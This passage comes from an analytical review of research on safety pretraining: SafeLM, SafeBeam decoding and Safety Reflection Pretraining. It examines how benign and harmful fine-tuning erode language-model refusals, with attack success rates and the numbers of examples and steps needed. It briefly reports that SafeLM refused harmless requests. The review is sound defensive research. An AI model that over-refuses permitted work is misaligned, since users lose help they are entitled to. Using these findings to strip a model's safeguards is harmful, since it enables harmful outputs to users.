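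This result is weaker than resistance to fine-tuning, which would mean that the safety-pretrained model kept much more of its post-training. It is still useful, because someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then gives it to students needs to know the final ASR, and 23.0% is clearly better than 38.8%. The pattern also fits Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity, since SafeLM appears to have had safer pretrained behavior to revert to.

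### Which changes to the data helped

To see which kinds of data mattered, the developers pretrained a series of models, adding one kind at a time. They then post-trained each model and fine-tuned it on GSM8K. The last column of the table gives the change from the row above.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
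| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education texts added | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | 8.3% | −14.7 |

*Safety Pretraining* gives two values for the moral education figure, 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the bar chart of this experiment. The second is probably correct, because the chart of the three training stages also gives 23.0% for the safety-pretrained model.

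Neither of the conflicting figures supports the paper's claim that moral education produced the largest gain. Moral education lowered ASR by 2.1 points if the true result is 23.0%, or by 5.1 points if it is 20.0%. Rewriting and refusals each lowered it by more than either amount. The results support only the claim that the model with all the data was the safest of the series.

The order of the additions also affects how useful each one appears. Moral education came last, when rewriting and refusals had already removed much of the problem, and it drew on the same material as the refusal dialogues. It might have looked more useful if it had been added first. The developers would have had to test it without the refusals to find out.

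The refusal dialogues look a lot like post-training data that the developers moved to an earlier stage, so their benefit could come from the larger number of refusals rather than the timing. A good control would be an ordinary model that received the same dialogues in post-training. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training did not reliably protect their models, so this control might have done worse, but their models and fine-tuning data were different.

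The changes seem to have left the model's general ability intact, so its safety probably doesn't come from being less able to answer questions of any kind. Across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%, against 42.8% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

Each row appears to be a single pretraining run, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. Fraser and colleagues found differences of several points between repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model, and pretraining adds more chance variation. The overall drop from 38.8% to 23.0% is much less likely to be due to chance than the 2.1-point difference for moral education.

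### What the tag and SafeBeam add

The best-known result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, depends on SafeBeam. It appears in the abstracts of both the first version of *Safety Pretraining*, from April 2025, and the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the first version's charts, the 38.8% is for the ordinary model without SafeBeam, and the figure for safety pretraining with SafeBeam is 8.3%, which differs from the abstract only by a rounding error or a small correction. Without SafeBeam, safety pretraining lowers the figure from 38.8% to 23.0%.

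The data therefore account for 15.8 of the 30.5 points, and the tags and SafeBeam together account for the other 14.7. The effects of tags and SafeBeam are hard to separate. The model with all the data but no tags scored 23.0% in the step-by-step experiment, and so did the model labelled "safety pretraining" in the three-stage comparison, which has no SafeBeam. If these are the same model, the effect of tags under ordinary decoding is unknown. If the second model did have tags, they made no difference without SafeBeam.

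Beam search could also have an effect of its own, because it favours probable text, while sampling also produces less likely openings, some of which may lead to compliance. Running plain beam search on the same model would show how much of the 14.7 points comes from using the tag.

The SafeBeam rows are encouraging because fine-tuning on GSM8K doesn't seem to have weakened the model's association between the harmfulness tag and unsafe text, even though GSM8K contains no such tags. SafeBeam cut the ASR by 60% before post-training (from 28.8% to 11.6%) and by 64% after GSM8K (from 23.0% to 8.3%). The model had largely stopped using what it had learned about harmful requests, but it could apparently still recognise harmful text about as well as before. This matches Guo and colleagues' conclusion about post-trained models.

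*Safety Pretraining* also tests a cheaper method, in which the model is pretrained in the ordinary way and sees the tag only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, this model had an ASR of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining. The developers conclude that tags learned late are brittle.

But the two models probably differed in more than the timing of the tag. The figure of about 8% matches the complete system, whose pretraining also included rewritten pages, refusals and moral education texts. Those data alone lower the ASR to 23.0%, and the other model had only ordinary pretraining. Isolating the effect of timing would require a model with all the safety data in pretraining and the tag only in instruction tuning. The section also doesn't specify the decoding method, though 8% suggests SafeBeam. If both models used it, adding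 the tag in instruction tuning still lowered the ordinary model's ASR from 38.8% to about 30%.

Whether SafeBeam should count towards durability depends on who controls the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service also generates the answers, so it can apply SafeBeam to every customer's model and accept the extra computation. For an open model, the person who downloads the weights chooses the decoding method. Most software uses ordinary sampling by default, and a school that fine-tunes SafeLM as a mathematics tutor might never hear of SafeBeam, in which case the relevant figure is 23.0%.

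### Why did training on safe text alone do worse?

Surprisingly, removing every page with a score above 0 (second row of the table) left the model more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K than filtering nothing did. The developers' explanation is that a model that never sees unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data could plausibly make a model's refusals easier to lose in fine-tuning. To refuse, a model must recognise that a request is harmful and have learned to refuse harmful requests. A model pretrained on the open web has seen scams, threats and hate speech, along with people objecting to them, so post-training only has to teach it to refuse what it can already recognise. The filtered model has to learn much of what counts as harmful from the same small set of examples that teaches it to refuse. Its refusals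 might then depend on surface features of those examples, so a few hundred steps of training on arithmetic could easily disrupt them.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* connects the result with a finding it attributes to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that removing harmful content can leave a model with a poorer understanding of harm, which makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

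The follow-up also provides evidence from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish two kinds of text using only a model's internal activations. If a probe succeeds, the model represents the difference in an easily readable form. The researchers trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, using the final layer's activations at the last token. The earlier a model had started training on rewritten pages, refusals and similar data, the better the probe worked, and tags made the difference larger. This supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to suitably presented harmful material to form a clear category of it.

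There are less interesting explanations too. The scoring method leaned towards false alarms, so the filter must have removed a good deal of harmless text on medicine, crime and history. Losing that text, rather than the unsafe text, might have made the model worse at judging sensitive requests. The increase could also be noise, since it was only 5 points and seems to come from comparing two single training runs.

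These results are only limited evidence against filtering, because the tests measure whether a model is willing to answer, and a willing model may still lack the dangerous knowledge that a useful answer would need. The filtered model also received no replacement for the removed pages. When the developers restored those pages in rewritten form, ASR fell by 10.2 points, to below that of the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

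### Does it matter when the safety data begins?

SafeLM's developers changed the corpus from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares models whose interventions (rewritten pages, refusals and, in one set of models, tags) began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The 0% model follows the original SafeLM recipe, and the other two were trained only on safe text until their interventions began. A fourth model, labelled 100%, received no interventions, like the filtered model above.

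They measured ASR at the same three stages, using two decoding methods. Ordinary decoding was top-*k* sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, favouring the more probable ones. They averaged ASR over five samples. The other method, SafeBeam, kept 10 beams. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model, according to the paper's results section. The last row is a separate test with adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that an automated search optimises to make a model comply.

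| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With SafeBeam, an immediate start (the 0% models) was best at all three stages. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's association between the tag and unsafe text, and the models that saw the tag earliest had the most training on it. Probes also separated safe from unsafe text best in the 0% models. The exception was the test with adversarial suffixes, where a delayed start made SafeBeam significantly more robust. The researchers call this surprising and offer little explanation.

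With ordinary decoding, the models that began on safe text alone and received the interventions later did better, but the paper is inconsistent about how much later. For the test after GSM8K, the results section favours a start at about 20%, while the corresponding chart's caption and the conclusion give 0% or 20%. The abstract recommends 20% to 60% and says that the benefits are clearest after benign fine-tuning. Only a 20% start fits all of these passages, and it would be unwise to read much more precision into the result.

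The ranking also does not show that the delay itself helped, because models that started earlier saw more safety data. The 0% model trained on the modified corpus for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not hold the amount of safety data constant. This is a serious problem for the SafeBeam result, because the model that did best both started earliest and saw the most tagged text, and either could explain its performance.

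For ordinary decoding, introducing safety data later might help because the model learns language from clean text first, but it might also hurt because the model sees less safety data. If both effects occur, the best starting point would depend on how densely the developers packed safety data into the rest of the run. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens could separate the effects of timing and amount. The model that starts safety data 20% of the way through the run would then need it 1.25 times as densely as the model that starts at 0%, and the model that starts at 60% would need it 2.5 times as densely.

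The experiment also included no model that received safety data early and then went back to ordinary text, which would be the cleanest test of whether what a model learns early in pretraining lasts. Except in the 100% model, the interventions continued until the end of pretraining. The experiment also lacked a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, so it can rank schedules for SafeLM's interventions but can't measure their advantage over ordinary pretraining. For that comparison, the relevant figures are the 38.8% and 23.0% in the original paper.

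Each pretraining run took six or seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 5,000 processor-hours, which largely explains why the runs were not all repeated with several random seeds. The error bands on the ASR charts seem to reflect repeated sampling of answers rather than repeated pretraining, so a difference between the 0% and 20% models that exceeds those bands could still disappear if the models were pretrained again.

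### One harmless dataset and one model size

Both papers test benign fine-tuning only on GSM8K. This is a convenient choice because the data is clearly not an attack, but it is unusual text, since every example is a short word problem with a worked solution. Alpaca and Dolly contain open-ended requests for advice, lists and essays, nearly all of them answered, so they come much closer to teaching a model to do whatever a user asks. Fine-tuning on Alpaca would therefore be a more relevant test for someone building a general assistant, but it is not known whether SafeLM's 15.8-point advantage would survive it.

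The papers also report ASR only before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't show how quickly safety was lost. Both models may have lost most of their refusals in the first hundred steps and then levelled off near where pretraining had left them. Or the safety-pretrained model may still have been getting worse when training stopped, and a second epoch might have closed the gap. Measuring ASR every hundred steps or so would distinguish these cases and take very little compute compared with pretraining.

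The other limit is the models' size. They have 1.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and they solved fewer than 8% of GSM8K's problems before fine-tuning. Safety pretraining could matter more or less in larger models. If the steeper initial loss that Ji and colleagues saw in larger models carries over, a safer pretraining corpus would matter more, because it would determine more of what remains after fine-tuning. But a larger model can also learn what harm looks like from ordinary web text, without rewriting or tags, so safety pretraining might add less.

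## How much harmful fine-tuning brings back harmful answers?

A few hundred harmful examples are enough to bring back harmful answers in SafeLM, and the minimum could be far lower. In one test, 330 examples repeated over several epochs raised SafeLM's attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to above 75%, and a model made safe only in post-training also ended above 75%. In another test, SafeLM had no measurable advantage after about 1,200 steps. SafeLM did much better in a third test, which diluted the harmful examples with mathematics problems. None of the three tests found the minimum, so it is still unclear whether safety pretraining at least delays the loss of safety.

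### Why mathematics is a gentler test

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, SafeLM was still 15.8 percentage points safer than the ordinary model. That lead may not remain after harmful fine-tuning, because harmful data affects refusals differently from benign data like GSM8K.

To choose its next token, a model gives each possible token *v* a raw score *z*ᵥ and converts the scores into probabilities *p*(*v*). If the training answer continues with the token *y*, the loss is −log *p*(*y*), and its slope with respect to each score is

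$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against this slope. It raises the score of *y* and lowers all the others, and the tokens that were most probable get the hardest push down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 97% of the time. The reply in a harmful training example begins with some other word, so training on it pushes the score of "Sorry" down with a strength of 0.97, where the maximum is 1. In reply to a mathematics problem, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.0001, so training on mathematics pushes its score down with a strength of only 0.0001. Mathematics training can still damage refusals as a side effect, because the same weights produce both replies. Harmful training penalises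 refusal directly until refusals become rare. A model that refuses more firmly receives a slightly stronger push away from refusal, but its score for "Sorry" also has to drop further before it stops refusing.

### What happened after 1,218 steps

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported an outside test of this kind in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, their paper on keeping biological knowledge out of pretraining. They used two 1.7-billion-weight assistants released by SafeLM's developers, one with ordinary pretraining and one called "filtered". They trained each assistant on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, once with full fine-tuning and once with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). Each run lasted five epochs at batch size 16, or about 1,218 steps. They then tested the resulting models on 250 held-out requests from the same dataset.

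The label "filtered" is misleading, because this is clearly not the model trained on safe pages alone. Its file name lists pages scored 0, rephrased pages scored 1 to 3, refusals for pages scored 4 and 5, and tags at 5%. That is nearly the whole SafeLM recipe, since the name leaves out only the moral education texts. The appendix doesn't mention SafeBeam, so the answers presumably came from ordinary decoding.

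GPT-4o graded each response on whether it refused and how correct and specific it was. These grades were combined into a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, which is not the percentage of requests answered. The table gives the scores after harmful fine-tuning, with and without three extra defences that O'Brien and colleagues had added beforehand.

| Extra defence | Ordinary, full | "Filtered", full | Ordinary, LoRA | "Filtered", LoRA |
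|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Training on wrong answers | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered variants were only slightly more resistant on average. Across the four rows, the average for full fine-tuning is about 0.55 with ordinary pretraining and 0.51 with the "filtered" model. That advantage comes entirely from the two rows with circuit breaking. In the rows without an extra defence, the "filtered" model scored slightly worse under both methods, but the differences of 0.01 and 0.03 are too small to be meaningful, since with 250 requests each average has a standard error of up to about 0.03. These rows therefore show no benefit from safety pretraining.

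Before any attack, the "filtered" model scored 0.00 and the ordinary one 0.16. The ordinary model's file name suggests that it had already gone through GSM8K training as well as instruction tuning, which would explain why it answered some harmful requests. If so, the "filtered" model started with an advantage, and the attack removed all of it.

Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text produces internal activations unrelated to the original ones, while the activations for harmless text stay mostly unchanged. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training in ways chosen to provoke unwanted behaviour, and teaches the model to behave well despite this. O'Brien and colleagues call both versions of circuit breaking effective, and both often worked against prompt-based attacks. A prompt containing examples of harmful exchanges raised the ordinary model's score to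 0.67, and circuit breaking cut this to 0.34.

Circuit breaking gave the ordinary model almost no protection against fine-tuning. It did help the "filtered" model, lowering its score from 0.56 to 0.38 under full fine-tuning and from 0.57 to 0.41 under LoRA. These drops are too large to be explained by the choice of test requests, though a score of 0.38 is still far from safe. Circuit breaking may have helped the filtered model more because safety pretraining gives a model a clearer internal category of harmful text to target. But adding latent adversarial training shrank the benefit, which is hard to explain and suggests that single runs may vary a good deal. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the defence on the same dataset they used for the attack, so it may work less well against unfamiliar harmful data.

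The third defence taught the models to give plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests. It failed against fine-tuning, and both models scored above 0.2 even without an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues take these results as support for a distinction between knowledge and propensities. They suggest that filtering can durably prevent behaviour that needs precise information, but not behaviour that needs only a certain style of response, such as attempting whatever a user asks. SafeLM's vulnerability to prompts supports the second claim. With examples of harmful exchanges in the prompt, the "filtered" model scored 0.85, higher than after 1,218 steps of harmful training, so it could evidently comply without any change to its weights.

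### What happened with 330 examples

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller dataset, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had collected, now paired with harmful answers. They were testing their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), and included SafeLM as a comparison because they knew of no other publicly available safety-pretrained model. They trained each model on the dataset for several epochs and measured ASR on a different set of harmful requests, DirectHarm4.

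Before this training, all the models had an ASR near zero on direct requests. Afterwards, both SafeLM and the post-trained baseline were above 75%. Li and colleagues plotted ASR against the number of fine-tuning tokens, but they discuss the two models together and do not report that SafeLM's ASR stayed low for longer under ordinary decoding. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's ASR somewhat, but it still exceeded 60%.

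The conditions slightly favoured the defender. Li and colleagues assumed that a company controls the fine-tuning service, so they mixed about 30 examples from each model's original post-training data into the harmful set, which would be about 8% of the combined examples. Guo and colleagues had used only ten safety examples to repair refusals after benign fine-tuning, so 30 could conceivably have helped, but not all of them would have concerned safety. Someone who downloads SafeLM's weights can leave out the post-training examples when fine-tuning.

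SafeBeam also seems much less effective after harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, it prevented 64% of the harmful answers that SafeLM gave with ordinary decoding. After harmful fine-tuning, SafeLM's ASR with SafeBeam was above 60%, so SafeBeam prevented less than 40% of harmful answers even if the ASR without it was 100%. The test requests differ, but a drop is expected because, after harmful training, few of the continuations SafeBeam can choose from are refusals.

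Harmful fine-tuning may also make the model less likely to produce the tag. SafeLM learned to give the tag a probability of roughly 5% inside unsafe text. Training on harmful answers without tags should lower that probability, just as it lowers the probability of "Sorry". Mathematics solutions contain no tags either, but training on them should have little effect because the model already gives the tag almost no probability there. This is only a prediction, because Li and colleagues did not measure the tag's probability after harmful training.

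The comparison between SafeLM and the baseline is limited because the two models differed in more than safety pretraining. Li and colleagues pretrained the baseline themselves on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while SafeLM was trained on about six times as much text. The models also had different post-training. These differences could have hidden a safety advantage for SafeLM.

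The second is the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which counted a response as harmful if it showed any willingness to comply, however vague, or if it discussed the request without firmly refusing. This is a reasonable way to measure lost refusals, but it scores a hesitant, useless answer the same as a detailed one. If safety pretraining made SafeLM's harmful answers less useful, this test would have missed it. O'Brien and colleagues used a grader that did consider correctness and detail, and they found no such advantage.

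### What happened when mathematics diluted the harmful examples

SafeLM's developers have not published a harmful fine-tuning curve. Their follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tests only benign fine-tuning. The closest available results are in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), which fine-tunes each model for one epoch on a mixture of GSM8K problems and harmful examples. Each model then answers 500 harmful questions, and a moderation model judges the responses.

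SafeLM needed about 3,000 harmful examples to reach roughly the ASR that the post-trained baseline reached with none. The baseline's ASR was 38.4% after fine-tuning on the mathematics data alone and 57.4% with 10% harmful data (about 750 examples). SafeLM's ASR was 23.2% with 20% harmful data (about 1,500 examples) and 40.8% with 40% (about 3,000 examples).

The same experiment includes a third model, which had ordinary pretraining and was later trained to imitate SafeLM. It wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities on them towards SafeLM's. After benign fine-tuning on pure mathematics data, it had an ASR of 21.4%, far below the baseline's. With 10% harmful data, the gap shrank to about six points (51.0% against 57.4%), and from 20% upwards it did no better than the baseline. SafeLM itself remained much safer at 20%, which is the best evidence so far that safety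 pretraining adds some resistance to harmful fine-tuning that later training doesn't easily copy.

Another possible explanation is that SafeLM was much weaker than the other two models and less inclined to answer anything, which might have led it to give fewer harmful answers after the same training. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 26.6%, compared with 49.6% for the baseline and 48.4% for the model that had learned from SafeLM. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM followed instructions less reliably than their own baseline and refused more harmless requests, including one for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare. Comparing SafeLM with an ordinary model of similar ability would help to settle whether this explanation is right.

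The fine-tuning may also have been unusually gentle. In the paper's separate benign test, which used the same four benchmarks as *Safety Pretraining*, SafeLM had an ASR of 0.8% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the baseline had 14.2%. *Safety Pretraining* reported 23.0% for safety pretraining without SafeBeam and 38.8% for ordinary pretraining. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, half of what SafeLM's developers used in their follow-up, and the models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling.

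Dilution itself probably accounts for some of the difference from the other tests. If a fraction *f* of the examples is harmful, the average gradient of a training step is

$$g=f\,g_{\text{harmful}}+(1-f)\,g_{\text{maths}}$$

where each *g* on the right is the average gradient from that kind of example. At *f* = 0.2, the harmful part has a fifth of the weight it would have in a purely harmful dataset. Repetition matters too. At 40% harmful data, SafeLM saw about 3,000 harmful examples once each, whereas O'Brien and colleagues showed their models 3,900 examples five times, or 19,500 in all. SafeLM may resist the lighter treatment and still give way completely under the heavier one.

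### How many examples does it take?

The smallest purely harmful dataset used on SafeLM in these tests had 330 examples, and fine-tuning on it raised the ASR above 75%. At most 330 examples are therefore needed to reach that level, at least with several epochs and a lenient judge. None of the papers tried the ten-example, five-step run that Qi and colleagues used on Llama-2-7b-Chat, so it is unknown whether SafeLM would withstand that run or fail just as quickly.

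The length of a successful fine-tuning run is a poor measure of how much training the attack needed. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier papers that had tried to restore biological knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest run in each ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and some researchers had trained for much longer than their attack required. Similarly, a high score after 1,218 steps does not show whether the model lost its refusals at step 10 or step 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually undoes existing defences within a few hundred steps, so both of their models had probably lost their refusals long before the end of training.

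A simplified calculation shows how much a final score can hide. Take two models that refuse a harmful request with probability 0.99 and 0.9999. The log-odds of refusal, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), start at about 4.6 for the first model and 9.2 for the second. Suppose each harmful step lowers the log-odds by 0.5*p*, so that training pushes hardest while refusals are still likely. (The 0.5 is arbitrary.) The probability of refusal then falls as follows:

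| Harmful steps | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 19% | 51% |
| 1,218 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The second model takes about twice as long to fall below 50%, but a test at step 1,218 would find no difference between them. O'Brien and colleagues' result is equally compatible with such a delay and with no delay. Li and colleagues measured ASR during training, so their curves could show a delay, but they do not state how many tokens it took for either model to lose its resistance to harmful requests. Their baseline was also pretrained differently, so the cause of any delay would be hard to identify.

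How useful a delay would be depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. Ten extra steps on a model of this size take very little time, so they would hardly slow down someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers. A delay would be more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, because its filter may catch most of a customer's harmful examples but miss a few, and the model might still refuse harmful requests after training on those few.

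## Does teaching a model to judge its own text make safety last?

Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP) trains a model to judge its own text every hundred words or so and to stop writing when the verdict is "unsafe". Li and colleagues, who developed the method, fine-tuned an SRP model on the same 330 harmful examples that had pushed SafeLM's attack success rate (ASR) above 75%. The SRP model's ASR was 7.00% when the company running the fine-tuning took two precautions to keep the model writing verdicts, and 79.50% without them. The fine-tuned model could apparently still judge harmful requests, but it didn't keep doing so on its own.

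### How the verdicts get into the text

First, a program splits every document in the pretraining corpus into sentences and joins neighbouring sentences into passages of up to about 100 words. It cuts a sentence only if the sentence alone exceeds the limit.

A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, then labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives the unsafe ones a category, such as violence. The program inserts this verdict between two tags after the passage. After an unsafe verdict, it also inserts an end-of-text token, which teaches the model to stop there. The model trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, so it learns to write verdicts the same way it learns to write other text.

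Post-training uses the same format. The program adds verdicts throughout the example answers but not to the users' requests. The classifier also judges each request, and the program puts that verdict at the start of the answer. An SRP model therefore judges a request before answering it, and if it starts on a harmful answer anyway, it can still stop at the end of each passage. In one test, the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer to a question about breaking into cars. The model wrote about one more sentence, labelled the passage as a non-violent illegal act and stopped.

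Unlike SafeLM's harmfulness tag, SRP's verdicts follow both safe and unsafe passages. They also work without SafeBeam because the model writes them as part of its answer.

Li and colleagues trained their SRP model and their baseline on the same data, 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu followed by a large public set of instructions that included refusal examples. Both models have the same 1.7-billion-weight architecture and differ only in the verdicts, so the baseline is a closer match to the SRP model than SafeLM is. They estimate that labelling 100 billion tokens with their software takes about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 processors.

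The paper has two versions, which use different fine-tuning tests. The main results below come from the second, dated November 2026. The first is still useful because it tested some of the precautions separately.

### What the provider has to do

The fine-tuning tests assume that a company sells fine-tuning as a service, so it controls both the training and the way the finished model generates its answers. It takes two precautions:

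- It mixes about 30 of the model's original post-training examples, complete with verdicts, into the customer's data.
- It changes the chat template, the fixed text that software places around each message. The new template starts every answer with the tag that introduces a verdict, so the model's next step is to judge the request.

The table gives the SRP model's ASR after fine-tuning. Before it, the model refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

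| Fine-tuning data | Both precautions | Neither precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful | 7.00% | 79.50% |

The right-hand column applies to open models, whose users can skip both precautions. Pretraining with verdicts gave almost no visible protection against harmful fine-tuning there, since 79.50% is about as bad as the results for SafeLM and the baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the problem of making safety last in open models to future work.

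For a company that sells fine-tuning, 7.00% is much better than any other result in these tests. But the template couldn't help the baseline the way it helps SRP, because the baseline wasn't trained to write verdicts. The fair comparison is therefore between whole systems, each with the precautions it can use, rather than between two sets of weights.

### Why harmless data removes the verdicts

Mathematics training hardly pushes down the probability of "Sorry" in an ordinary assistant, because the assistant almost never starts a solution with that word. But an SRP model starts every answer with a verdict, even when the question is a mathematics problem. If the model gives the verdict's opening tag a probability of 0.99 and the training solution starts with an ordinary word, the push against the tag has a strength of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

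Fine-tuning on benign data without verdicts directly trains an SRP model to stop writing them. This may be worse than losing ordinary refusals as a side effect, because the SRP model learned to refuse in answers that began with a verdict and has had little practice refusing without one.

Results from the first version of the paper fit this explanation. In that version, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four kinds of model on GSM8K for five epochs and on the 330 harmful examples for 20 epochs. They also tried mixing in 200 original post-training examples, but did not describe a template that forces the model to give a verdict. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

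| Model | GSM8K alone | GSM8K + 200 originals | Harmful alone | Harmful + 200 originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 17.17% | 0.50% | 83.67% | 71.08% |
| SafeLM | 56.00% | 8.33% | 84.92% | 76.08% |
| Verdicts in post-training only | 60.08% | 0.17% | 85.00% | 71.00% |
| SRP | 41.42% | 0.00% | 80.50% | 68.33% |

After training on GSM8K alone, both models that had learned to start answers with verdicts were more harmful than the ordinary baseline. Including verdicts in pretraining as well lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by nearly 19 points, but SRP's ASR was still 24 points higher than that of a model with no verdicts. SRP's ASR without precautions was lower in the second version, at 20.75%, but this was still a large rise from near zero.

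SafeLM's 56.00% is also surprising, because it is far above both the baseline here and the 23.0% that *Safety Pretraining* reported after GSM8K. Five epochs are harsher than one, and the baseline is not a close match for SafeLM. Even so, the result suggests that SafeLM's advantage after one benign run may not hold after another.

The second column shows how far a provider can get without safety pretraining. Adding 200 of the original post-training examples, about 3% of the combined data, brought even the ordinary baseline down to 0.50%. Li and colleagues drew these examples at random from all the post-training data, so they were not just refusals. For benign fine-tuning, then, most of the protection came from adding these examples, whether or not the model's pretraining data had included verdicts.

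### Which precaution stopped the harmful answers?

The same 200 examples helped much less against harmful data. SRP still ended at 68.33%, although the examples made up about 38% of the combined set. The second version mixed in only about 30 examples, yet its ASR was 7.00%. The template was the main addition, so it probably explains most of the difference. But other details changed too, including the model that judged the answers, and the second version's main comparison removes both precautions at once.

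The original examples may fail to keep a model safe during fine-tuning on harmful data because the model can learn to write verdicts for some requests and not others. This is safe with GSM8K, where the model can learn to solve mathematics problems directly and still write verdicts for other requests, including harmful ones. But a model trained on harmful data can learn to answer harmful requests directly, which is unsafe, while still writing verdicts for the mostly ordinary requests in the original examples.

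A simple formula shows what forcing a verdict could change. Let *q* be the probability that the model starts its answer to a harmful request with a verdict, *u* the probability that this verdict is "Unsafe", and *a* the probability that it complies if it skips the verdict. Suppose that an unsafe verdict always prevents a harmful answer and a safe one always leads to compliance. Then

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=(1-q)\,a+q\,(1-u)$$

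The template sets *q* to 1, so the ASR is 1 − *u*. As an invented example, a model might write a verdict 10% of the time after harmful fine-tuning (*q* = 0.10), comply 88% of the time when it skips the verdict (*a* = 0.88), and label 93% of harmful requests correctly when it writes one (*u* = 0.93). Without the template, its ASR is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.07, or about 80%. With the template, its ASR is 7%, although it is no better at recognising harmful requests.

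The drop from 79.50% to 7.00% is therefore what we would expect if the model could still recognise harmful requests but had stopped checking for them. Benign fine-tuning seems to have had a similar effect on SafeLM and on ordinary post-trained models. Measuring the verdicts directly, with and without the 30 original examples, would show whether those examples also helped preserve the model's judgement.

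The first version also tested a stronger precaution, in which the provider's classifier adds verdicts to all the customer's data before training. After harmful fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.00% for both SRP and SafeLM, and 0.08% for the ordinary baseline. The classifier had presumably marked the harmful examples as unsafe, so training on them taught the models to stop. This worked on all three models, so the protection came from the classifier.

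GSM8K with added verdicts was a better test of what the model already knew. Mathematics should only produce safe verdicts, so a model that had never learned when to write "Unsafe" couldn't learn it from this data. The ordinary baseline ended at 25.75%, compared with 0.92% for the model that had learned verdicts only in post-training and 0.75% for SRP. Learning verdicts beforehand therefore made a large difference here, but including them in pretraining added almost nothing.

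The scoring in the first version slightly favoured models that write verdicts. An answer counted as harmful only if a language-model judge found it harmful and it contained no refusal phrase or unsafe verdict. A model could therefore write part of a harmful answer, label it unsafe and still pass. If the model stopped at the verdict as intended, it would write only about one harmful passage, but that passage could still contain something useful to someone seeking to cause harm.

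### Does it help to learn the verdicts in pretraining?

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Li and colleagues also built a model that learned verdicts only in post-training. In the second version's tests, with the provider's precautions in place, both this model and SRP stayed safe after benign fine-tuning, but SRP had a lower attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning. This is the paper's best evidence on real text that putting verdicts in pretraining makes safety more durable.

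The first version found no clear difference between the same two kinds of model after harmful fine-tuning with 200 original examples. SRP's figure was 68.33% and the other model's was 71.00%, each with a reported spread of about five points. The versions may differ because pretraining improves the verdicts without making the model more likely to keep writing them, so better verdicts help only if the template makes the model write one.

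Tests of the verdicts themselves support this. In the first version, SRP correctly labelled 87.6% of unsafe answers, compared with 61.0% for the model that had learned verdicts only in post-training. It also caught 95.0% of harmful requests, compared with 86.8%. However, it raised more false alarms, correctly labelling 55.7% of safe requests, compared with 65.9%.

Some of those false alarms may come from the classifier that labelled the corpus, which correctly classified only 62.6% of the same safe requests. The false alarms don't seem to have made the assistant much less useful in ordinary conversation. On 300 everyday requests from Alpaca, the SRP model gave a helpful answer 96.00% of the time and the ordinary baseline 93.67%. The two models also scored within a point of each other on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

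Pretraining a model to judge its own text does little for safety if post-training leaves those judgments out. In one test without fine-tuning, the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue it. The figures are from the first version.

| Where the model learned verdicts | ASR when the answer was started for it |
|---|---|
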